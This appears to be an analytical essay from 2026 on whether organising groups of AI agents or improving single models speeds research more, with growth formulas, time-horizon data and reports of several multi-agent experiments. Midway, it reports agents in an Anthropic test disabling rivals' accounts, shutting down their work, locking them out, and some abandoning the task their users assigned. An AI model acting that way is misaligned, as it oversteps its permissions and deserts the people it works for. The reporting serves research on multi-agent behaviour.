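In early 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira built several generations of tools in which a person chose the direction, pointed agents to the literature and checked each result before work continued. None of the tools got far enough for them to judge its results. They concluded that the structure had been "mostly in the way", because the agents kept stopping to wait for them.

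They replaced these tools with a simple procedure. They described a topic or a whole field and what lay outside it, but supplied no scientific ideas. They gave the agents a folder of papers, along with software and permission to find or install more. They asked for substantial, original and correct work and told the agents not to stop at a publishable result. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every finding, and the agents had to correct any problems it found. Later, they asked the agents to write papers, with five fresh reviewers at every stage, and to prove suitable results in Lean.

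Thousands of agents took part over a few weeks, all working on one computer. Most ran on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000 at the companies' normal prices.

By 25 September 2026, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They had also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments on catalysts, but no one had carried these out. One draft disproves a published conjecture about approximating products of several variables, and its main result has a Lean proof. Another concerns how large a heat reservoir must be when a system of size N can exist in two phases. Earlier work had shown that a reservoir on the order of N² was large enough. According to the draft, the required size grows only as N¹·⁵ for the systems it covers.

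Gusev and Bernal Neira consider most of the output solid work of ordinary importance. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, though a full review would take them months.

The pair's experience shows that agents can produce a lot of research without an elaborate system around them. It is weaker evidence that such systems do harm, because several things changed at once. During the year the models improved, the workflow software was dropped, and people stopped approving each step. The newest models were not essential, since some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for almost two months. But even that model came out months after the pair began building tools.

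Their procedure also kept more structure than the phrase "plain instruction" suggests. People set the scope, as Törnberg recommends, and a fresh agent reviewed every result. Some of this review used a model from a different company. They mainly removed human supervision and a fixed sequence of steps, neither of which is among Törnberg's principles.

The two proposals also suit different situations. Gusev and Bernal Neira owned all of their agents, so they had little need for rules against free-riding or appeals against an unfair editor. When a journal accepts work from thousands of operators, its editors cannot assume that those operators share the journal's aims.

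The pair see their experience as an example of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods that use more computing power eventually beat carefully designed ones. If this applies to institutions, the benefit of designed rules should shrink with each new generation of models. Törnberg's argument implies that some benefit will remain, because better models can still share blind spots or pursue goals that nobody approved.

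### An experiment that could decide

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, shows how to test rules while keeping the agents the same. Four buyers and four sellers traded an imaginary good. The buyers valued it at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and it cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The most they could gain together in a round was

(100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120

When agents submitted sealed offers and a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, they achieved 88.6% of the possible gains. Changing only the trading rules, so that agents bargained in randomly assigned pairs, reduced this to 56.4%.

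The best rules depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% with sealed offers but only 35.2% in a continuous auction, where agents arrive one at a time and can accept an earlier offer or post a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% with sealed offers and 81.4% in the continuous auction. Testing only one model could therefore lead to choosing the wrong institution for another.

A similar experiment on research would give some groups Gusev and Bernal Neira's instruction and others a set of designed rules, with the same models, tools and total tokens. It would also test versions with one rule missing, such as the plain instruction without its fresh reviewer. The tasks should include both open problems and problems whose answers the researchers know but the agents don't. Experts would check a random sample of the claims without knowing which group produced them. Researchers would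 repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models to see whether the benefit of designed rules shrinks as models get stronger.

The final scores of AutoScientists on the language model task varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Researchers would also need about 17 runs of each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two sets. Gao and colleagues ran each reduced version once.

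### Founding an institution and learning whether it works

Agents can found an institution in minutes. An AutoScientists group can write a new list of teams whenever its members agree to, and the agents' journal in the 936-agent study began handling papers within the last week of the project. This speed doesn't show whether the new arrangements are any good. An institution's age is not strong evidence of its quality either. Referees first wrote reports for the Royal Society 176 years before Schroter and colleagues published their trial with planted errors, which showed how much reviewers miss.

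Agents can also make testing much faster when a program can score the results. An AutoScientists group using a single processor averaged 9.7 minutes per experiment on the language model task. At that rate, two sets of 17 runs, with 50 experiments in each run, would take 11 to 12 days on one processor, or about eight hours with the runs in parallel on 34 processors.

Many of the effects that Törnberg wants to measure take longer to appear, because agents may need time to find ways around a rule. The value of a finding can also depend on what others do with it. An operator could open a journal today but would not know whether its reviewers had chosen well until other researchers had tried to use or replicate its papers.

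## Does organisation or the single model improve faster?

Operators can rewrite a group's rules overnight, but every few months they can also replace its models with better ones. One way to compare the two is to write the group's output as a product:

K = q · n^λ · g

K is how much sound research the group produces in a given time, q is individual capability, and n is the number of agents. The parallelisation exponent, λ, describes how much extra agents add. The institutional multiplier, g, is the factor by which better organisation raises output when the models, their number and the computation stay the same. The formula is only an illustration, since research output isn't really a single number and q and g have no agreed units, but it helps to separate gains that are easy to confuse.

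If λ is 1, ten times as many agents produce ten times as much. Lower values make extra agents much less useful:

| λ | Output with 10 times the agents | Output with 100 times the agents | Agents needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 32 times as many |

Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

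ln K = ln q + λ ln n + ln g

The rate at which a quantity's logarithm rises is its proportional growth rate. So if λ stays constant,

growth of K = growth of q + λ × growth of n + growth of g

Suppose q grows at 40% a year, n at 100% and g at 10%, all continuously compounded. With λ at 0.2, output grows at 40 + 20 + 10 = 70% a year. Crediting organisation with all the growth that didn't come from better models would put its contribution at 30%, three times the true figure. Organisation improves faster than the single model only if g grows faster than q, and in this example q grows four times as fast.

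### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent λ comes from the economics of growth. Charles Jones introduced it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). (Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge, is a different economist.) In Charles Jones's model,

new ideas per year = δ · L^λ · A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. Jones allowed λ to be less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. When more people look for the next idea, more of them find the same one. The other exponent, φ, is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if the easy ideas have already gone.

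Earlier models had in effect set both exponents to 1, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen about fivefold since 1950, with no lasting increase in productivity growth. In Jones's version, the stock of ideas grows at the rate δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). This rate stays constant only if the growth in L^λ exactly offsets the drag from A, which gives

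growth of A = λ × growth of L / (1 − φ)

With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0, a research workforce that grows by 2% a year increases the stock of ideas by only 1% a year.

Among agents, λ also has to account for communication overhead, and λ can be very low. The average score in the *Agensh* tests rose by about 6% each time the group doubled in size, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.08. That probably understates the gain in useful work, because the last tests a group passes are likely to be the hardest.

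Organisation can change λ as well as g. A shared list of unfinished tasks, for example, prevents duplication, and large groups have more duplication to prevent. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the output of ten agents by 26% but doubles the output of a thousand. A rule that looks hardly worthwhile in a small trial could therefore be valuable in a large one.

The formula for K leaves out A, the record of earlier results. As the record grows, a group may produce more each month without any improvement in its models or rules. In a fair test of organisation, every group therefore has to start with the same record. Otherwise, growth in A will look like growth in g.

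### How fast single models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how quickly individual agents improve. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, though the agent usually finishes several times faster. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time humans take.

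In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold each year. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

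By 2026 the best agents were becoming too capable for the existing tests, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evaluation in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Weaker judgment matters for research, where choosing a good question is often harder than carrying out the work.

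If q grew in step with the time horizon, g would have to double every 131 days to keep up. That would take about seven compounding improvements of 10%, or one every 18 days. Finding improvements that keep building on one another might be harder than testing them, since researchers with enough processors could compare two sets of rules on AutoScientists' language model task in about eight hours. When Kim and colleagues held the models and computation fixed, the best team design multiplied performance by 1.8 on one task, while the worst cut it by more than two-thirds on another. These are one-off changes, so they don't show how fast g grows.

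However, an agent that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as much research. If q grew only as the square root of the time horizon, it would double every 262 days, and organisation would have to improve by 10% every 36 days to match it.

Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were nearly as easy for AI as tasks taking 2 minutes. Models passing through that range would have seemed to improve faster than they did. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this is less of a problem for comparing current models.

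The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam used a general index of AI capability to estimate METR-style horizons for models that OpenAI and Google use internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in real use and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. Some real requests may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse, and four months is a short time to measure growth. But if Naam is right about the slower rate, organisation would not have to improve as quickly to outpace the single model.

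METR's time horizon also leaves out most of the work that groups are useful for. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because people could easily divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, which is hard to speed up by adding agents because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A group could therefore make rapid progress on a large search or survey while its members' time horizon stayed the same.

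### Two models and 45 agents looking for bugs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing models and organisation, in experiments with several Claude models and groups of different sizes. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents could share information on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid.

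Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinated group found 266 using 27 million. The independent agents therefore found 3.2 per million tokens and the group found 9.9, so coordination seems to have tripled efficiency.

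Much of this advantage came from where the agents searched. About half of the group's findings were outside the core directories assigned to the independent agents. Inside those directories, the group made about five findings per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that measure. This rate slightly understates the group's efficiency, because it includes the tokens the group spent searching elsewhere. The benefit of organisation was therefore between almost nothing and a factor of three, depending on whether it includes the freedom to choose where to search. I would include it, since deciding who works on what is one of the main jobs of an institution.

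The two methods shared only 12 findings, so using both would have uncovered more than either alone. Agents in the coordinated group also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic predicts that groups like this will eventually outperform uncoordinated search.

Changing the model made a bigger difference. A group organised in the same way but running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, less than a sixth of Mythos Preview's 266. These are totals, and the two groups may have used different numbers of tokens. The models also belong to different product lines, so the gap does not measure the gain from one generation to the next. Still, in this experiment a better model seems to have helped at least twice as much as better organisation.

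### Larger groups building a game

The agents looking for bugs did not depend on one another's work. To study a project in which they did, Anthropic asked groups to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. It varied three things:

- the model, using Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview
- the number of agents, from 10 to 80
- the instructions, which told agents simply to form teams, described the teams they should form, or made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it

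Each group worked for 12 hours with a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version of the program. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that groups merged. It also measured code sharing, or how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

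As groups grew from 10 agents to 80, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, their agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few, because changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

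The different instructions had little effect. Anthropic changed only what it told the agents and kept the same forum, repository and way of merging changes. Asaria and colleagues distinguish instructions from institutions, and this experiment tested instructions more than institutions, so it doesn't show that models matter and organisation doesn't. An institutional change might have required another agent to approve each pull request, or limited how many an agent could have open at once.

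Merged code is also a poor measure of a game's quality. Every group's game was bad, with a confusing interface and a steep learning curve, and none ran at a speed suitable for people. The newer models coordinated better but didn't produce better games, which Anthropic attributes partly to poor taste. The experiment suggests that the formula's λ depends on the model, but it can't be used to measure how much K improved.

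### Sharing facts, settling conflicts and waiting in line

Anthropic also tested whether agents could use knowledge scattered among them. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time.

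This is a large difference for a task that every model could do alone. The weaker groups failed because their members did not mention what they knew or went along with the apparent consensus. A better model removed most of the loss. A simple rule that every agent must list its facts before anyone states a preference might have done the same for the older models, but Anthropic did not test such a rule.

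In another test, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes gave false information. Nobody had warned the agent about this, but it could detect the false information by noticing contradictions. As the false information became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Better models may therefore be less easily misled by a false paper in a shared record.

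Greater capability had mixed effects when agents' goals conflicted. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never resolved. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability also made them quicker to use force.

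In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by holding a tournament over which language made the program run fastest. The losers accepted the result and gave up the task their users had assigned them. The agents had created a small institution for resolving disputes, which the older models had not managed. The tournament was not entirely fair, since the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

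Some failures look easier to fix with rules than with better models. When agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, they sent it automatic requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. An ordinary queue would probably have helped more than smarter agents, because each agent had a reason to keep asking as long as the others did.

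Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from stronger individual intelligence, but the results only partly support this. The newest models coordinated much better in several tests, though the improvement was uneven and good behaviour in one test did not guarantee it in another.

### Why models and organisation are hard to separate

The formula treats q and g as independent, but a change in one can change the other. Better models make organisation more useful when they can do what an institution depends on, such as noticing a false report or raising a fact that contradicts the majority. For example, a journal whose reviewers cannot find errors gains little from a good appeals process, but the same process may be worth having with better reviewers.

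Better models can also make organisation less necessary. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams helped less as the single agent improved. An agent that can keep a whole project in mind doesn't need a shared plan as much. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. As models improve, organisation will tend to lose value for work that one agent can already do, but large groups may need better models to function at all on work far beyond any single agent.

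Organisation also affects the models, because groups of agents now do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

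If that estimate is roughly right, even a single improvement in organisation could have lasting effects. Suppose a company reorganises its agents and gets 20% more AI research from them. The gain in g happens once, but the company may then improve its models faster for as long as it keeps the new arrangement. In growth accounting, this would appear as faster growth in q, even though organisation caused it.

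### What the two Fermat runs can and cannot tell us

Anthropic's second formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was 9.2 times as fast as the first. The speedup doesn't measure progress in models or organisation alone, because the second run had a newer model, far more agents, different tools, no human steering, and a head start of milestones and proved lemmas.

The increase in agents alone could explain anywhere from a little of the speed-up to all of it. The first run used "dozens" of agents. If that means 50, the second had 20 times as many. The extra agents would make the work 1.8 times as fast at a λ of 0.2, 4.5 times at 0.5, and 9.2 times at about 0.74. Formal proofs are unusually easy to divide among agents, so even a λ of about 0.74 is possible.

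The second run used only a third as many tokens, which is hard to attribute to having more agents because larger groups usually use more. The newer model may have wasted less effort, but the lemmas and milestones also saved work. The first run had some help too, as Anthropic reports that its failed attempts had supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

The history of the first run is better evidence that organisation matters. Anthropic's agents repeatedly lost track of the project until they moved to Prove2Me, and then they finished it. The later team managed without that platform, which might mean a better model had made it unnecessary. But Martin and colleagues gave that team a shared database and a ready-made list of milestones, which partly replaced it. Two further runs would help separate these explanations. One would give the older model the second team's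 tools and starting material, and the other would give the newer model only Prove2Me.

### Whether the next gains will be social

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in Science, argues that intelligence will grow through interaction among many people and agents, as it has before, rather than through a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let societies coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand the economy they made possible. Evans and colleagues therefore want developers to put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents.

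They also see social organisation inside single models. In earlier work, Evans and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through problems with something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Encouraging this kind of exchange improved the models' accuracy. Models also began to do it more when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

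That finding could support either side. It suggests that organisation is valuable even within one agent, but also that ordinary training can produce useful forms of organisation inside the model. If that continues, some gains that now require a group will become part of q.

The historical argument has a similar limitation. Human brains changed very little between the first writing and the first scientific journal, so most of the enormous growth in what people could do had to come from larger populations, better institutions and accumulated knowledge. Individual AI models, however, are improving quickly, and history has no example of institutions outpacing individuals who improve every few months.

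The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Holme points out that groups can also make their members less sensible, and that academic science seems to get less from each additional investment. Holme suggests that collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, and that collective stupidity may now roughly cancel it out. If so, agents trained on that knowledge might get stuck in the same place. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true, and suggests finding out before going further. Holme also recommends not arguing by analogy with human society, because future agents may have little in common with people.

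Holme's objection is a good reason not to assume that g is greater than 1. Some of Kim and colleagues' teams did much worse than a single agent, and agents in Anthropic's experiments sabotaged one another. But the recent results in mathematics make it hard to believe that agents are stuck at the present limits of human knowledge. Those results don't show how much of the progress came from working in groups.

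A third view, from Gusev and Bernal Neira, is that models improve over months while institutions change over years, so a new review policy or curriculum will take effect only after its designers' models are obsolete. They are describing universities, journals and other human institutions. Agents can change their own rules much faster, as the founding of the Journal of Agent Research showed. But those changes may not be improvements, and groups that still depend on human journals, funders or laboratories are partly limited by how fast those institutions move.

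### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would hold the models and computation fixed, vary the institutions, and repeat the comparison for each new generation of models. Kim and colleagues did part of this by testing five designs on nine models with equal budgets. Chupilkin did something similar with trading rules. Both studies could measure how well each design worked with each model, but because the set of designs was fixed, they could not measure how quickly people or agents find better ones.

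The smallest useful version would combine two models with two sets of rules. Here are some invented results, in verified findings for the same amount of computation:

| | Last year's rules | This year's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 100 | 130 |
| This year's model | 200 | 300 |

The new rules raise output by 30% with the old model and 50% with the new one, so organisation has become more useful as the model has improved. The new model still contributes more than the new rules, because it doubles output under the old rules and multiplies it by 2.3 under the new ones. If output with both the new model and the new rules were 210 instead of 300, the rules would add only 5% with the new model, and organisation would have become less useful.

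Two years are not enough to distinguish a lasting growth rate from the effect of a single good idea. Researchers would need to add a new row and column for each of several generations, with the same budget each time for finding better rules. That budget has to count towards a group's total, since a group that uses most of its computation to redesign itself has less left for research. People could write the rules for some groups and agents for others, which would also show whether agents are better than people at improving the agents' institutions.

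To separate λ from g, the experiment would include groups of perhaps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with the same budget per agent. A single agent would also get a whole group's budget, to test whether a group is needed. Every group would start with the same papers and tools. Some tasks would divide easily, and others would require a long sequence of dependent steps.

The tasks would have to be new in each round, because later models may have been trained on published ones. Percentage scores would stop being useful once groups approached 100%, so it would be better to measure how much time and computation a group needs to reach a verifiable result. Companies retire old models, so the researchers would need models with downloadable weights or an agreement to keep older ones running.

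Some evidence suggests that such an experiment would be worth running. In the 936-agent study, only the laboratory with a set replication procedure produced papers that scored clearly better than human ones. A randomised test of that procedure, repeated with later models, could show whether the advantage lasts. Whether organisation or the single model improves faster may well depend on the field. For example, organisation could improve faster in the search for new materials, while models could improve faster at long mathematical arguments that nobody knows how to split into parts.

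## What limits the pace: computation, experiments and human attention

The formula K = q · n^λ · g describes how much research a group of agents produces, but most research projects also include steps that agents cannot speed up, such as growing cells. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the consequence for computers in 1967. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, Amdahl's law says that the whole job runs faster by a factor of

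1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents can do 90 days of that work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes ten, so the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster than before. Doubling the agents' speed would then save less than half a day, while halving the time spent on the remaining work would save five days.

The law assumes that the project still needs all the same steps. A group that can do a lot of thinking using few resources may be able to avoid some experiments by planning, but people disagree about how far planning can replace experiments.

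### What computation costs

The price of a run varies enormously. OpenAI has not published a dollar figure for the Navier–Stokes run, but Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars. The same estimate includes a guess that the run cost OpenAI about one million, less than the several million that Bubeck mentioned. Gusev and Bernal Neira's own four-week run would have cost a few hundred dollars per potential paper.

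At those prices, a small university group can afford a lot of theoretical research, though not ten thousand agents on one problem. Research on AI is more expensive, because trying out a new training method means training models. Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would have to wait for processors to run their experiments.

### Whether computation would cap AI research

Economists often describe this kind of dependence with the formula

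R = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the rate of research progress, C is the computation available for experiments, L is the amount of research work that people or agents do, and a is the weight on computation. ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above 0, more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments indefinitely, but if it is below 0, progress has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. The table shows how much faster research would go if C stayed the same and a were 0.5.

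| ρ | 100 times the research work | Unlimited research work |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 7.7 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 10 times | no ceiling |

With ρ at −1, the formula matches Amdahl's law for a project in which half the time goes to work that can't be sped up. Small differences in ρ change the ceiling a great deal but are hard to detect in advance. For example, a company with 100 times the research work would see a speed-up of 6.0 or 7.7 in two cases whose ceilings differ by a factor of 32.

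Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well researchers and computation can replace each other. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ). A value above 1 means that a fixed supply of one input puts no ceiling on progress. One version of their analysis gave about 2.6. The other allowed for the growing amount of computation needed to experiment on the best models as they get larger, and gave a value close to zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra processors. Data from four companies cannot settle which version is right, especially since companies tend to hire researchers and buy processors at the same time.

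Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* that AI progress has depended on experiments and data as well as reasoning, so automating reasoning alone would soon bring little further gain.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) thinks ρ is probably close to 0 and that a shortage of processors would not slow progress much at first. Researchers can learn a lot from small models, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same processors. More capable researchers can also choose more informative experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. Davidson adds that economists' estimates of ρ come mostly from ordinary industries, where nobody has multiplied one input a hundredfold while holding the other fixed.

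The argument about small models depends on how well they predict what happens in large ones. Some methods help small models but not large ones, and a company has to use a lot of computation to find out which methods those are.

METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast by October 2026. That fits every row of the table, because the lowest ceiling is a factor of two. The company was probably also adding processors during that time. A much larger acceleration at a company whose computing supply had barely grown would be evidence against a low ceiling.

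Better organisation can let a group do more research with the same amount of computation. The laboratories on AgentRxiv sometimes ran the same experiment without knowing it, and a shared list of experiments in progress would have saved that computation. But a group can only save as much computation this way as it was wasting.

### Brain cells in 32 minutes

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research announced that they had used agents to find leads in data from mouse brains. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the project as a way to find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in minutes instead of months. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents connected the results of gene-disruption experiments with the scientific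 literature in 32 minutes.

The experiments took much longer. Orelli (2026) reports in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* that the company disrupted 1,947 disease-associated genes in 74 mice and measured gene activity in more than 7.7 million of their brain cells. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) that this took several months. One of the brains pictured in the paper on the atlas, *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, came from a 37-day-old mouse, and more computation could not have shortened the time it took to reach that age.

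Using assumed rather than measured reading times, the researchers estimate that one person would need several months to a year to do the agents' analysis. A human team could have divided the reading to finish sooner. But suppose making the atlas took four months and the analysis would have taken a person six. The agents would then have cut the total from ten months to four, making the project 2.5 times faster, although the analysis itself was thousands of times faster.

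The project also isn't finished. One lead connects the gene Dctn1 with cholesterol production, which raises the possibility that faulty cholesterol transport contributes to nerve cell death. Researchers still have to test this in a laboratory.

Using a group seems to have improved the reports. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports, one from the group and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. In 60 judgments, they preferred the group's report 45 times and the single agent's ten times, with five ties. In the largest task, the group cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. But the group presumably used far more computation, and a persuasive explanation with many references can still be wrong.

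### A new enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, which adds up to more than two years of work for one agent. The search was fast because scientists had already collected and sequenced the DNA.

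In early October, nobody knew what the system did. Biologists can sometimes infer what a DNA sequence does from its resemblance to one whose function is known, but to be sure they usually have to make the enzymes and watch them work.

It is also unclear how much of the search the agents thought of themselves. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents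 sped up the search but contributed less to choosing what to look for.

### Agents running a physics laboratory

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out a whole study, including the measurements. The apparatus uses microwave pulses to control the spins of certain defects in diamond and light to read them. People assembled it and set its safety limits. Agents then acted as proposers, principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist, manager and reviewers.

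Choosing a question took about 30 hours. The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals, including every one in the first 17 batches, because their results were already known, their logic was faulty, their questions were unimportant or no experiment could test them. The proposers worked separately but kept having the same ideas. Of the first 56 fresh proposals, 52 belonged to a few recurring types. The manager noticed the pattern and told later proposers to avoid those types, and the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

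The agents finally chose to ask how many calibration measurements it takes to predict how the spins will respond to any sequence of up to L pulses. The spins all respond slightly differently, and nobody knows exactly how. The accepted proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements would be enough. The principal investigator then proved that the exact minimum is L² + 1, which reduces the number for three pulses from 91 to 10.

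Testing the prediction was slower. The principal investigator rejected the first experimental design because an ordinary method of filling in missing values would have given the same predictions. The first full run with a better design met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had fixed in advance, but it failed two control checks. The signal had drifted up by 7.6% over the morning and then jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The agents classified the result as inconclusive, changed the procedure and measured again for six hours. The new result, in thousandths of the signal unit, was 40.0 ± 0.4. The agents' theory had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and the rival methods had predicted zero.

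The agents could not shorten the six hours, which consisted of 21,600 one-second measurements. Their rules made the study longer, since a less careful group would have published the first run. But a false result could have wasted much more than a day of later researchers' time. The manager's list of overused ideas more clearly sped up the work, through a change in organisation with no change in the models.

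### How differently fields have sped up

If experiments limit the pace, theoretical fields should speed up more than experimental ones. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, looked for this pattern in papers posted to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Outside computer science, submissions had grown by about 8% a year until late 2025. From December 2025 to September 2026, they were 17% above that trend. The change came shortly after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods.

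Mathematics was 27% above its trend and astrophysics 9%, while quantitative biology was 12% below. A survey had found that mathematicians were among the slowest to adopt AI agents, so adoption doesn't explain the differences between fields. The best comparison is within particle physics, where theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Another measure showed similar increases in both, though the estimate for experimental papers was much less certain.

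This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts, but the finding concerns the number of papers published. An experimental group might use agents to get more out of each dataset without publishing more often.

### A proof that machines checked in a day

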